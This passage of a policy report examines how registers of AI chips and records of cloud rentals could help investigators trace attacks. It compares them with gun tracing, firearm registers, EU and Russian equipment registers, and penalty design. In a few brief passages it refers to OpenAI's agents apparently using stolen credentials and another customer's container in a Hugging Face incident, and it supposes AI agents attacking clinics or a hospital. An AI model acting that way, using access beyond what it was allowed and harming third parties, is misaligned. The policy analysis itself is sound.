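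A dated record of how much computing power each customer used would be better still. Katten advises data centres to track the computing power allocated to each group of customers across linked sites, so they know when they are approaching the threshold. If the cloud company kept those figures by the hour, the police could rule out every customer who was using no chips on the night of the break-in. A monthly total would be enough to check the threshold but much less useful to the police.

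The National Law Review points out that the rule, like the Chip Security Act, does not cover data centres in the United States. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, partly to prevent cyberattacks. The requirement would also have applied to their foreign resellers (Rapa and Evans, 2024, *U.S. Department of Commerce Publishes Proposed Rule*). This proposal was much closer to what an incident investigator needs, because it addressed misuse by any foreign customer, not just access by companies from listed countries. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as not enacted in the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025.

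Customer checks are least useful when an attacker hijacks an honest customer's account. Suppose a Danish university rents 64 H100s, and someone steals a password from it and uses 16 of the chips for an attack. The cloud company has checked the university thoroughly and its records are correct, but they lead the police to the university, which knows nothing about the attack. Traffic in the Hugging Face case similarly led to an innocent customer of Modal.

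To trace the intruder, the police would need the time of each login, the internet address it came from and the password or access key used. They could then compare these details with the university's normal use and ask the intruder's internet provider for a name. Fleet Intelligence might show that 16 chips were busy at three in the morning, but the cloud company's login records would show that someone other than the university was using them. Neither Malaysia's planned disclosures nor the US customer checks include login records, so the police could get them only if the cloud company had chosen to keep them long enough.

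## Firearm registration and tracing compared

Police in the United States trace hundreds of thousands of guns each year without a national list of gun owners. They follow a gun's serial number through sales records, much as an investigator might follow a chip through a flow record. Canada and New Zealand have tried stock registers, which list the guns that each licensed owner has. All three countries publish success rates or coverage figures, whereas the earlier calculations for AI chips had to use invented ones.

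### How a US gun trace works

The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) runs the country's only centre for tracing crime guns. It accepts requests only from law enforcement agencies that are investigating a crime. As ATF's *National Tracing Center* (2025) describes it, a trace has four steps:

1. Police recover a gun and send ATF its markings, including the serial number.
2. ATF uses the markings to identify the manufacturer or importer, and asks which business received the gun.
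3. ATF follows the gun from one business to the next until it reaches the dealer who sold it to the public.
4. The dealer looks up the sale and gives ATF the buyer's name.

A trace usually ends with the gun's first buyer. Federal law does not require an unlicensed person who sells a gun at a gun show, for example, to keep any record of the sale. If the first buyer has sold the gun, the police have to find that buyer and ask who has it now.

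Dealers keep the records while they are in business. Many large manufacturers and wholesalers let ATF search their electronic records, but only by serial number, and ATF does not keep a copy. A dealer that closes has to send its records to ATF within 30 days. ATF used records from closed dealers for 46% of the 1.28 million traces that agencies requested in 2022 and 2023, according to its *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis*.

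The United States has a central register for a few types of weapon, such as machine guns, but not for ordinary pistols, rifles or shotguns.

### Where traces succeed and fail

ATF received 654,879 trace requests in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Facts and Figures for Fiscal Year 2025*. The most recent detailed results are for guns that police recovered in the United States in 2023. ATF identified a buyer for 79.8% of these 515,121 guns, up from 74.7% in 2017.

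The buyer is often not the person police are looking for. The table combines ATF's figures for 2022 and 2023 and shows each result as a share of all requests.

| Result of the trace | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| ATF found no buyer | 20% |
| ATF found a buyer, but someone else had the gun | 44% |
| ATF found a buyer, but nobody knew who had been holding the gun | 25% |
| ATF found a buyer, who still had the gun | 10% |

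Police recovered guns in 2023 a median of 2.9 years after the last known sale by a dealer, which leaves plenty of time for guns to change hands. The median fell from 4.2 years in 2017 to 2.1 years in 2021, then rose again. ATF treats a gap of less than three years as a possible sign of trafficking, and about half of the guns traced in 2023 had a gap that short.

ATF's *Crime Guns Recovered and Traced Within the United States and Its Territories* (2024) explains why traces failed between 2017 and 2021.

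| Reason ATF found no buyer | Share of all requests |
|---|---|
| Police sent incomplete or invalid details of the gun | 7.2% |
| The dealer's record was missing | 5.0% |
| The gun was too old or predated the 1968 marking rules | 3.4% |
| The serial number was partial, incomplete or erased | 2.5% |
| The gun belonged to the military, police or another public body | 1.3% |
| Other reasons | 3.4% |

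Unreadable serial numbers caused only about one in nine failed gun traces, while bad details from the police and missing dealer records together caused just over half. In gun tracing, then, clerical mistakes cause more failures than tampering does. Proposals for chip registers nevertheless emphasize tampering, which makes sense when the suspected cheat is a foreign government. Software that reads a chip's number automatically would avoid many clerical mistakes, provided that someone also recorded each sale correctly.

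In 2025, ATF inspectors most often found that a business had not kept an accurate, complete and timely record of the guns it acquired and sold. They cited this violation 40,763 times in 8,472 compliance inspections. ATF carried out about one inspection for every 15 licence holders, so most businesses probably were not inspected that year.

Privately made guns are a growing problem because they may have no serial number, or one that somebody copied or invented. Police sent ATF 1,629 suspected examples in 2017 and 19,273 in 2021. Part of this increase came from ATF teaching police to recognise and report such guns, and ATF thinks its figures still miss many.

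Everytown (2026), an American gun control group, cites an ATF total of 92,702 privately made guns for 2017 to 2023 and puts this at 4% of traced crime guns. That percentage is consistent with dividing by the number of guns that ATF traced to a buyer. The total is about 3% of all trace requests. Subtracting ATF's earlier total for 2017 to 2021 leaves roughly 54,700 for 2022 and 2023, or 5% of requests in those years, although ATF may have revised the earlier figures since.

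### Canada's register of rifles and shotguns

Canada has required owners to register handguns since 1934. A 1995 law extended the requirement to ordinary rifles and shotguns, or "long guns", and gave owners until 1 January 2003 to register them. The national police force, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, took over the programme in 2006 and published its own evaluation, RCMP (2010).

The evaluation puts the cost of the whole firearms programme, including licensing, background checks and other work besides registration, at C$1.22 billion between 1995 and early 2007, before subtracting C$128 million in revenue. For the 2008–09 financial year, the programme planned to spend C$86.5 million, of which C$22.3 million, or about C$3 per registered gun, was for registration.

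A spokesman for the public safety minister said that Canada's long-gun register had cost C$2 billion. A report that the RCMP commissioned in 2009 estimated that abolishing it would save only C$1.6 million to C$4 million a year, according to Maclean's' *Savings would fall between $1.6 million and $4-million*. The C$2 billion is a total for past spending, while the savings estimate is what Canada would save each year if it stopped registering long guns but still licensed owners and registered handguns.

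By March 2009 the register contained 6.7 million long guns, but nobody knew how many were missing. A critic quoted on openparliament.ca's *C-391* page, which covers a bill to end the register, claimed that fewer than half of the country's long guns were registered. The RCMP looked up the long guns that police had seized since November 2008 and found 46.5% of them in the register. Police do not seize guns at random, so this figure is not a good estimate of coverage. People who commit crimes may be less likely to register their guns, but a registered gun is easier for police to find and seize.

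From 2006 the government made compliance worse by repeatedly offering amnesties to owners who had not registered, while also trying to abolish the register. The RCMP found that many owners concluded they no longer had to register, although the law still required it. The register also had errors from the start, with some guns entered several times under different serial numbers. By 2010 staff had cut the error rate for registrations from 2% to 1%, but guns that owners had never declared were still missing from the register.

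Canadian police used the register heavily, but seldom to trace a gun. In 2009 they made an average of 9,806 queries a day:

| What police searched for | Queries a day | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A person's name | 6,722 | 69% |
| An address | 2,606 | 27% |
| A serial number | 271 | 3% |
| Something else | 207 | 2% |

Officers mostly used the register to check whether someone had guns before knocking on their door, or to find out how many guns to collect after a court banned someone from having them. The total number of queries also overstates deliberate use, because several police forces had set their computers to query the register whenever an officer looked someone up in the main police database.

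If a chip register followed the same pattern, investigators would mostly search it by company, as an inspector checking OpenAI's clean-up after the Hugging Face attack would have done.

The RCMP's tracing unit handled about 3,500 guns a year and found that a high percentage had been smuggled into Canada. A Canadian register could show at most that such a gun was unregistered. To find the buyer, the unit would need sales records from the country where a dealer sold the gun, just as Malaysian officials might need a Taiwanese server maker's records to identify a chip.

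The RCMP recommended keeping the register. It was evaluating its own programme, but it also described the programme's mistakes in detail, so its recommendation deserves some weight. Parliament still abolished the long-gun part in 2012 and ordered its records destroyed, while handgun registration continued.

### New Zealand's register

New Zealand had licensed gun owners for decades without recording most of their guns. Replying to an information request, McIlraith (2019) wrote in *Police Registration, Seizure and Theft Data* that the police could not tell how many guns 236,937 licence holders possessed. The government decided to create a full register after a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch in March 2019. The register opened on 24 June 2023, and Parliament gave licence holders until mid-2028 to join.

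The figures below come from Scoop's *Firearms Registry Cracks 400,000th Firearm*, New Zealand Police's *NZ gaining a complete picture of all lawfully-held firearms* (2026) and the Firearms Safety Authority's *Firearms Public Dashboard* (2026).

| Date | Licence holders in the register | Share of all licence holders | Guns in the register |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 81,400 | 36% | 400,000 |
| 22 June 2026 | 138,115 | 63% | 683,435 |
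| 31 August 2026 | 153,311 | 70% | 715,982 |

At the pace of July and August 2026, everyone would be in the register by about mid-2027, a year early. The last few thousand will probably take longer, because they include people who have ignored every reminder.

The number of guns is harder to predict. In June the police expected 1.1 million by the deadline, which assumes that each remaining holder has about five guns, like those who had already registered. But between June and August the register gained 15,196 holders and only 32,547 guns, or about 2.1 per new holder. If the remaining 65,000 holders also add 2.1 each, the register will contain about 850,000 guns.

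This could have an innocent explanation. The Lawyer Mag's *Government releases regulations for the first comprehensive Digital Firearms Registry* describes a rule that a licence holder who buys a gun must register all their guns within 30 days. Collectors and keen hunters buy often, so they would have registered early, and people with one old rifle would have registered last. But late registrants may also be declaring only some of their guns, and the totals are consistent with either explanation.

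The 30-day rule would suit AI chips. The earlier proposals had trouble with chips that companies already own, because a register that records only new sales would take years to catch up. A government could instead require any company that buys new chips to declare its entire stock. Large cloud companies buy constantly, so they would all be in the register within months. A dealer that only sold old chips would be missing unless selling also triggered the duty to declare.

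Like Canada's, the New Zealand register has powerful opponents. Nicole McKee, the minister responsible for gun law, ordered a review of whether it improved public safety. Inside Government's *Firearms Registry review begins* quotes her as saying there was concern that it was "not tackling criminal firearms use", and that owners found it demanding and worried about their privacy. The government published the review in May 2025, when barely a third of licence holders had registered, so it was early to expect any effect on crime.

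McKee's party, ACT, argued that the coalition had not gone far enough in reviewing the register, and she still opposed the register when the cabinet approved new gun laws, according to Indian Weekender's *NZ Cabinet Approves Major Overhaul Of Gun Laws*. The Arms Act 2026, which replaced New Zealand's 1983 gun law, keeps universal registration, according to RACS, the Australasian surgeons' college, which had campaigned for it. The Act moves decisions about gun regulation from the police to a new independent agency.

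The register covers lawful owners, and police have begun using it to check on them. RNZ (2026) reports that after an investigation into illegal hunting in North Canterbury, police seized 31 guns and suspended six people's licences. When police find guns during other investigations, they can now use the register to check who should have them.

### Solving crimes and preventing them

A gun record might help police solve a crime after it happens, or it might make crimes less common. These claims need different evidence.

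The best evidence that traces solve crimes comes from individual cases. After a gunman killed seven people at a parade in Highland Park, Illinois, in 2022, ATF traced a gun he had left behind to its original buyer, whom police had not yet identified as a suspect. They arrested him within hours. In January 2023 a gunman killed eleven people near Los Angeles and fled. Police recovered a gun and found no match in California's own database, but ATF identified the suspect by tracing the gun through sales records.

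Both examples come from ATF (2026), a fact sheet that ATF published to defend its tracing centre, so they are presumably among the centre's greatest successes. It also claims that about 75% of requests produce a lead police can use to solve crimes, but does not report how many of those crimes police solved, or how many they would have solved anyway.

ATF's other figures give a rough estimate of how often a trace identifies an unknown offender. In 2022 and 2023, ATF found the buyers of about 259,000 guns whose possessors were unknown. When police knew both people, the buyer and the possessor were the same person 19% of the time. If that rate also applied to the 259,000 guns, traces would have identified the possessor about 48,000 times in two years, or in just under 5% of all requests. The true number is probably lower, because people who buy a gun in their own name have more reason not to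 leave it behind, and some of these guns may not have been used in a crime.

The evidence on whether Canada's firearm register helped investigations is mostly opinion. In a survey, 81% of trained police users agreed that the register had been beneficial during major operations. Other officers told the RCMP's evaluators that the register was irrelevant to them because they always assumed a house might contain a gun. The evaluators did not compare cases in which police used the register with similar cases in which police did not.

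To study prevention, the evaluators collected coroners' records of gun deaths from every province and territory for 2001 to 2004. Deaths fell by about 12%. The evaluation breaks down each year's deaths by cause and type of gun, so the change for each group can be estimated. The table sets total deaths in 2001 at 100.

| | 2001 | 2004 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All gun deaths | 100 | 88 | −12% |
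| Suicides | 79 | 67 | −15% |
| Homicides | 19 | 19 | +2% |
| Deaths from long guns | 72 | 61 | −16% |
| Deaths from handguns | 25 | 23 | −8% |

Handguns offer a rough comparison, because owners had to register them long before 2001. Deaths from long guns fell about twice as fast as deaths from handguns, which is consistent with long-gun registration having saved lives but fits other explanations equally well. The same law required every gun owner to have a licence by January 2001, with background checks and safety training for new applicants. The deadline for registering long guns came only in January 2003, halfway through the period. The evaluation acknowledges that other social and legal changes may have contributed, but does not try to separate their effects.

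Almost the entire fall was in suicides, while homicides hardly changed. Tracing a gun after a death does nothing to prevent a suicide, but a register can help beforehand. In one case in Quebec, relatives of a suicidal man asked police to remove his guns, and officers used the register to see how many to look for. They also found some that he had never registered.

Evidence about gun deaths is therefore a poor guide to the effects of registering AI chips. A chip register could prevent incidents only if it made companies more careful or if officials used it to inspect them, and neither is much like taking a rifle away from someone in distress.

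### Guns and AI chips compared

The table lists the main differences and how each affects the case for a register of AI chips.

| | Guns | AI chips | Effect on the case for a chip register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 7.4 million in Canada's register in 2009 | Roughly 20 million shipped by late 2025 | Small |
| Price | Usually hundreds or thousands of dollars | $34,000 for an H100 in 2022 | Favourable |
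| Makers | 21,367 licensed in the United States | Fewer than two dozen suitable factories in 2023 | Favourable |
| Working life | Can exceed 50 years | Typically three to six years | Mostly favourable |
| Home manufacture | Possible and increasingly common | Practically impossible | Favourable |
| Holders | Mostly private individuals | Mostly companies | Favourable |
| Hiding them | Easy | Hard for a large cluster, easy for a few chips | Favourable for large clusters only |
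| Use from a distance | Rare | Normal | Unfavourable |
| Harm from a single unit | One gun can kill | Training needs many chips, running a model needs few | Favourable for training only |
| Evidence left behind | Often a gun or cartridge | Usually network traces | Unfavourable |

Registration costs about the same for a cheap object as for an expensive one. By 2007, Canada's programme had cost about C$170 for each of the 7 million guns in its register, including licensing. That is a lot relative to the value of an old shotgun, but it would be only about half a percent of the price of an H100, so even a badly run chip register might be affordable.

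The biggest advantage of registering chips rather than guns is probably the small number of makers. American gun manufacturers range from large companies to small workshops, and ATF reports that the number of licences of the main type for making guns more than tripled between 2011 and 2023. ATF relies on all of these businesses to mark their guns and keep records. A government that wanted to record every advanced chip at the factory would need to deal mainly with TSMC. Homemade chips without identifiers would also be a much smaller problem than ghost guns are for police, because nobody can make an H100 at home.

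Between 2017 and 2021, ATF failed to trace about 66,000 guns because they were too old or predated the 1968 law requiring serial numbers. Guns will have this problem for decades, but most unregistered AI chips would wear out within six years. However, scrapping chips creates more paperwork, and a holder can falsely report a chip as scrapped.

Companies are also easier to register than private gun owners because they need accounts and insurance, and many want to buy more chips. A person who holds a gun illegally has no reason to register it, and under *Haynes v. United States*, a 1968 Supreme Court decision on self-incrimination, the US government may be unable to punish that person for failing to. But criminal groups and smugglers would avoid a chip register for the same reasons.

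A gun and an H100 both fit in a drawer, but unlike a gun, an H100 needs power and cooling to run, which makes 100,000 of them very hard to hide. The 16 chips in the Norwegian example, however, would need only about as much power as eight electric kettles, which a small workshop could supply.

A register could miss many small holders and still help control training, because training an advanced model takes thousands of chips. American gun dealers must tell ATF about anyone who buys two or more handguns within five business days. About 10% of the guns that ATF traced to a buyer in 2023 came from multiple sales. A similar rule for chips would make it harder to exploit CNAS's proposed exemption for purchases of eight or fewer. Two orders of eight from the same seller in one week would trigger a report, but one order from each of two sellers would not, unless someone combined the sellers' records.

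Remote use is a strong argument against a chip register, because the owner and the user of AI chips are often different from the first day. Someone who fires a gun is almost always holding it, but the buyer and the holder are still usually different people. A cloud company does at least have a contract with its tenant, which police can't expect from someone who sold a gun to a stranger three years ago.

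### What is left at the scene

A gun trace begins when police recover a gun with a serial number. If the shooter takes the gun away, police may still find a cartridge case with marks that match those on cartridge cases from other shootings. ATF's network for comparing these marks produced 193,269 leads in the 2025 fiscal year. A match does not identify the gun's owner, but it can show that two police forces are looking for the same gun.

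In the Hugging Face case, the closest equivalent to a cartridge match was that Hugging Face and OpenAI had both found the same stolen credentials and outside account. Even a perfect list of chip owners would have been of little use to Hugging Face because it had no serial number to look up, just as a perfect list of gun owners is of little use to police who have not recovered a gun.

An investigator can still copy the method of a gun trace by starting from an internet address and a time. In the Norwegian example, the trace would go like this:

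1. The clinics' technicians find the address that the attack came from and the exact time.
2. A public register of internet addresses names the network's operator.
3. The operator's logs identify the cloud company's server that was using the address.
4. The cloud company's records identify the reseller that was renting the server.
5. The reseller's records identify its customer, which turns out to be a shell company.

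Like an ATF trace, tracing the user of a rented chip depends on each business recording whom it supplied and answering when asked. But a chip's sales history would lead only to the cloud company, so the police would need rental records to identify the reseller and its customer. They would then need bank records or login data to find the person behind the shell company.

Some of ATF's rules would work well for these records. An authorised office could search a cloud company's records only by address and time, as ATF searches by serial number, so the government wouldn't need to hold a list of every customer. The rules could also require a cloud company or reseller that closes to hand over its rental records within 30 days. This could matter because records from closed gun dealers helped with nearly half of all traces, and the small companies that rent out AI chips may not last long either.

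Timing is a bigger problem in tracing computers than in tracing guns. A dealer's record of a gun sale is still useful three years later because it describes a single event. An internet address can pass from one customer to another within hours, so the trace fails if any company in the chain has deleted its logs or set its clock wrong.

Attackers can also hide by using somebody else's machine, as OpenAI's agents did when they worked through a container belonging to a Modal customer. This resembles a gun trace that leads to a person whose gun was stolen. American dealers must report a stolen gun within 48 hours, so ATF may already know about the theft when police find the gun. The owner of a hijacked container may not notice anything wrong, because the container is still there and still working.

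If police seize the chips, they can trace the serial numbers as they would a gun's. As in most gun cases, they then have to find out how the chips got from the last recorded buyer to the people who had them.

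## Registers of data centres and mining machines, and the design of penalties

The European Union and Russia already run large registers of computing equipment. The EU collects energy figures from data centres, and Russia lists its cryptocurrency miners, who run specialised computers to earn digital coins. Both have had to persuade owners to report what they have, as anyone running a register of AI chips would, although neither built its register for incident investigations.

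### The EU's data-centre database

The EU set up its data centre database under the Energy Efficiency Directive, a 2023 law meant to cut energy use. A European Commission regulation requires operators to report on every data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment. That is enough power for about 500 H100s, and half the one-megawatt threshold that some researchers have suggested for registering AI sites. The first reports were due on 15 September 2024 and the second on 15 May 2025, according to EUDCA, the European industry association. Operators now file by 15 May each year, generally for the previous calendar year, according to the National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026).

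Most operators did not report by the first deadline. The Green Web Foundation, a non-profit that tracks the energy use of the internet, puts participation at around 36%. The Journal, an Irish news site, later gave the EU's figure as 38% of eligible sites, or around 770. The difference doesn't show that participation has improved, because both figures could describe the same 770 filings with different estimates of the number of eligible sites (about 2,140 for 36% and about 2,030 for 38%). The Commission considers only 80% of the data reliable. If the errors are spread evenly, the database has usable figures for about 30% of the sites that should be in it.

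The second round ran into concerns about confidentiality, according to Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026).

The directive leaves penalties to the member states. Germany's 2023 energy efficiency law caps fines at €100,000, roughly the launch price of three H100s. The Green Web Foundation knew of no consequences anywhere for operators that had not reported. Only 18 Irish data centres reported. According to gov.ie's *Data Centre Energy and Sustainability Performance Reporting Obligations* (2025), operators already had to report under the Commission's regulation, even though Ireland was still writing the directive into its own law in early 2025.

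Most of these operators are ordinary companies with large, visible buildings, so they probably weren't trying to hide. Filing took work, and operators who didn't file faced few consequences. A chip register without enforcement could start just as badly, even if nearly every owner were honest.

An investigator would learn little from the database beyond the operator's name. If the building in the Norwegian example had been in Sweden, an EU member, the landlord would have had to file, because 4,000 H100s draw about 4 megawatts. But the reports mainly cover electricity, water, cooling and waste heat. Operators of colocation sites also have to collect some data about their tenants' equipment, a requirement that Uptime Institute (2025) calls "unworkable". In the second round of reporting, that requirement covered only equipment installed after 6 June 2024. The database can also be out of date,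 since a site that opened in January 2026 might not have to file until May 2027.

Journalists have found even the energy data hard to get. For Lighthouse Reports' *Data Centre Silence* (2026), reporters requested the full data from all 27 member states. Many requests failed because officials considered the information confidential or did not have it, according to TechRadar's *Most data centers are still refusing to say*. Police would have a better claim to confidential records but could still lose time if their own government didn't hold them.

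In September 2026 the Commission proposed using the reports to give each data centre a public efficiency label. Operators might then have a commercial reason to file, because customers could notice which data centres had no label, but operators expecting a bad grade would have a new reason not to file.

### Russia's register of miners

Russia legalised cryptocurrency mining in November 2024. Companies and sole traders that mine, and operators of sites that host mining machines, must join a register kept by the Federal Tax Service. According to www1.ru's *Over 1,000 miners registered in the Federal Tax Service register* (2025), they must give the authorities details of their transactions and their wallet addresses, which work like account numbers. They must also report the type, quantity and specifications of their machines, according to an article republished by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange.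 Private individuals can mine without registering if they use no more than 6,000 kilowatt-hours a month, about what eight H100s use running constantly.

The register had just over 1,000 miners by the end of May 2025. The tax service later reported more than 5,500, including 1,500 companies, according to CryptoRank's *More than 5,500 new miners register crypto operations with Russia's tax service*. The later total seems to include individuals who report their coins but don't have to register, so the register itself probably grew much less than fivefold. An estimated two-thirds of mining businesses have still not registered. That estimate is less certain than the count of registered miners, because nobody has a list of the unregistered ones.

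The Russian government has tried to find unregistered miners through their electricity use. In July 2025 it sent a separate register of mining equipment to regions with a lot of mining, according to The Block's *Russia rolls out crypto mining equipment registry amid crackdown on illegal miners* (2025). The register links the type and capacity of the machines to electricity data so officials can spot unusually high use. The method suits mining machines better than AI chips because miners usually run their machines at full power all day.

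Registered miners also have to list the external internet addresses through which their machines connect. This rule took effect on 30 May 2026, and miners must report any change within five working days, according to Acsour, a business services firm. These addresses would help an incident investigator more than any other information in the registers. The Portuguese technicians had an internet address and a time, so one search of a register with this field could have given them a company's name, though not the tenant's. Adding internet addresses to a chip register would cost little.

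Russia required miners to register before it had settled on penalties for those who didn't. Some officials suggested an amnesty to bring in more miners, while the Ministry of Justice proposed harsh penalties for those who stayed unregistered. The register of miners has grown since 2025, but it is hard to tell how much the threat of penalties contributed, because the equipment register was introduced in the same period and more miners would probably have joined anyway.

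### How large a fine has to be

Suppose that a company owns 5,000 unregistered chips worth $150 million, or $30,000 each. Hiding them earns the company an extra $15 million a year, perhaps because forbidden customers pay higher rents. The authorities have a 10% chance of discovering the chips in any year. These numbers are invented. An owner who weighs only money will register if the expected fine is larger than the gain:

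chance of detection × fine > yearly gain

0.10 × fine > $15 million

fine > $150 million

The fine has to exceed the full price of the chips. The table shows how the minimum changes with the chance of detection.

| Yearly chance of detection | Fine must exceed |
|---|---|
| 5% | $300 million |
| 10% | $150 million |
| 20% | $75 million |
| 50% | $30 million |

Doubling the chance of detection halves the minimum fine needed to deter an owner from hiding chips. That minimum is the same if the owner plans to hide them for several years. With a 10% chance of detection each year, the chance of being caught within five years is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵), but the owner also collects the gain each year until caught.

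A fine deters only up to the amount the owner can pay. If a shell company owns the chips and has only $40 million that a court could reach, a fine of $150 million deters no more than one of $40 million. For the fine to deter, the authorities would then need a 37.5% chance of detection each year, which is a lot to expect of an agency like BIS.

The calculation also fails for an owner who wants to use the chips for a crime. Someone planning to attack a hospital already risks years in prison, so a fine for not registering 16 chips would hardly deter them. Prosecutors could still find the offence useful, because it might be easier to prove that a suspect had unregistered chips than that the suspect gave an agent its instructions.

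### Comparing penalties

Legislators could choose from several kinds of penalty. The table applies them to the company with 5,000 chips.

| Penalty | Cost to the company | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fine of $1 million | Less than one month's gain | Too small for large owners |
| $30,000 per chip | $150 million | Expensive for honest mistakes |
| $100,000 per day | $36.5 million after a year | Owners who have waited longest owe most |
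| 3% of turnover | $150 million if turnover is $5 billion | Almost nothing for a shell company |
| Forfeiture of the chips | $150 million when new | Falls as the chips lose value |
| Personal liability | Fines or prison for managers | Prosecutors must prove what each person knew |
| Loss of chip supply | Profit the company would have made on new chips | No effect on owners who need no more chips |

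A fine per chip is the simplest way to match the penalty to the number of chips concealed. It needs some tolerance for error, because a company with 50,000 chips could easily leave 50 replacements off the list, which would cost it $1.5 million at $30,000 per chip. The law could allow small discrepancies if the owner corrects them within a few weeks.

Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Tying fines to turnover works well for large developers, but less well for a company that exists only to own chips, unless the law counts the turnover of the whole corporate group.

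Forfeiture can penalise owners who have no other assets, as long as officials can find the chips. After two years the 5,000 chips might be worth half as much, and the threat of losing them would then deter the owner only if the chance of detection was above 20%. Seizure can also hurt people who did nothing wrong, such as a lender who accepted the chips as security or a hospital that was renting some of them.

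Personal liability gives managers a stronger reason to register chips, because they cannot pass a prison sentence on to shareholders. But prosecutors would have to show who decided to leave the chips off the register, which is hard when several people in a company each assumed someone else was filing the form.

Outside the United States, cutting off a company's supply of new chips may be the most practical penalty. Nvidia can refuse to sell to a company in Malaysia without winning a court case there. If the company expected to earn $50 million a year from new chips over the next three years, losing them would cost it about as much as a $150 million fine.

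### Current export penalties

A US register could use the penalties that already exist for breaking export controls. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a court can impose criminal fines of up to $1 million per violation and sentence individuals to up to 20 years in prison. Without a criminal trial, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can impose civil fines of up to about $374,000 per violation (adjusted for inflation in 2025) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also ban a company from exporting or receiving American goods.

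If the company in the example had illegally exported its 5,000 chips, the maximum civil fine would be $300 million, enough to deter it even if the chance of detection was just over 5%. But failing to file a form has no obvious transaction value. If BIS treated the missing report as one violation, the maximum would be $374,000, which the company would earn in about nine days by hiding the chips. If BIS counted each missing chip as a separate violation, the maximum would be nearly $1.9 billion. A law creating a register should therefore define what counts as one violation.

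In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, an American company that makes chip-design software, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. The penalty was serious, at roughly three times the value of the sales (about $45 million), but it came about four years after the last sale. A company that hid AI chips today could wear them out before a similar case ended.

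### Paying people to report

The Stop Stealing our Chips Act aims to make detection more likely by paying people who report violations of US export controls. A whistleblower whose original information leads to a fine would receive between 10% and 30% of what the government collects. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, BIS would have 120 days from the bill becoming law to set up a secure website for reports. It would have to open an investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible report, then update the whistleblower every 30 days. Employers could not dismiss or harass employees for lawful reports. Federal employees could not claim awards for information they found as part of their jobs.

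A fund of export-control fines would pay for the awards and the programme. The bill provides no new money, and its sponsors modelled it on a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, according to Dakota War College's *Rounds Introduces Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American AI Chips into China*. BIS is a small agency and could struggle to investigate the many reports it might receive from people hoping for an award.

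If the hypothetical $150 million fine were for an export violation and BIS collected all of it, the whistleblower would receive between $15 million and $45 million. The company earns only $15 million a year from hiding the chips, so it could hardly afford to pay everyone who knew to stay quiet.

Suppose that 20 employees know about the chips and that an award gives each of them a 1% chance of reporting in any year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports is:

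1 − 0.99²⁰ = 0.18

Together with the 10% chance that the authorities find the chips another way, this raises the total chance of detection to about 26% and lowers the fine needed to deter the company to about $57 million. Real employees talk to each other, so their decisions would not be independent. But even a modest effect could be worth more than a large increase in fines, and it would cost less than inspecting every data centre.

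The whistleblower awards would be least useful in the cases where investigators need the most help. Someone running 16 chips alone has no colleagues who could report it. A foreign smuggler with no money in the United States may never pay the fine, and the whistleblower would then receive nothing. Awards also require a violation of export law, so an employee who reported that an American company's AI agents had attacked a hospital from a data centre in Virginia would probably not qualify.

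The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026. The wtfvote.us page *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* lists the bill's last action as "Held at the desk", which means the House has received it but not sent it to a committee. Representatives Tom Kean and Julie Johnson had introduced a House version in December 2025 (Edwards, 2025, *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Strengthen AI Chip Export Control Enforcement*).

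The whistleblower bill may not pass before a new Congress takes office on 3 January 2027. If it doesn't, its supporters will have to introduce it again. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) lists three chip bills as part of the Senate's defence bill, and the whistleblower bill is not among them.

### Late registration and theft

A fine large enough to make owners register on time can stop them from registering late. Suppose the fine is $200 million, comfortably above the minimum, and that owners who register late have to pay it in full. A company has already hidden its 5,000 chips, which will last another three years. Registering now costs $200 million for certain. Continuing to hide them has an expected cost, after subtracting the gain, of:

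(0.10 × $200 million) − $15 million = $5 million a year

Allowing for the chance that the authorities catch the company early, the expected cost over three years is:

$5 million × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = $13.6 million

The company should not have hidden the chips, but now that it has, it will keep hiding them unless registering late costs less than $13.6 million. A late fee of $5 million or $10 million would therefore work much better than the full fine. Such a fee would not encourage other owners to start hiding chips, because each year of hiding would still cost them more on average than it earned, and they would have to pay the fee as well.

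BIS already reduces fines for companies that report their own violations, but the reduction may not be large enough. For serious violations that a company reports itself, the guidelines set a starting fine of up to half the legal maximum. If the company had illegally exported the chips, the starting fine could be $150 million, more than ten times what it would be willing to pay. BIS can choose a lower figure, but a company deciding whether to confess cannot count on that.

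The same problem can hide evidence of a theft. Suppose burglars steal 16 of a small firm's 32 unregistered second-hand H100s and use them to attack a chain of clinics. With a fine of $30,000 per chip, reporting the burglary could cost the firm $960,000, so it has a strong reason to say nothing. The police may then never learn when the chips disappeared or see the security footage.

The law could waive the penalties for failing to register chips if the owner quickly reports them stolen. American gun dealers have 48 hours to report a stolen gun, and chip owners could have the same deadline. The waiver should not cover liability for an attack carried out with the chips, because an owner who lent them to an attacker might invent a burglary once the attack was in the news. Even a false report would give the police a named person to question.

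### Amnesties

An amnesty lets people register late without penalty for a limited time. The United States held one for machine guns and similar weapons in November 1968, lasting about a month. Afterwards, people who had missed it had no legal way to register a weapon they already held. Canada held repeated amnesties, which helped convince many owners that they no longer had to comply.

In the calculation above, expecting an amnesty does not make hiding chips worthwhile, because each year of hiding already loses money on average. Owners behave differently if they take repeated amnesties as a sign that nobody will enforce the law. If an owner thinks the chance of a fine is 2% rather than 10%, the fine would have to be $750 million to deter them.

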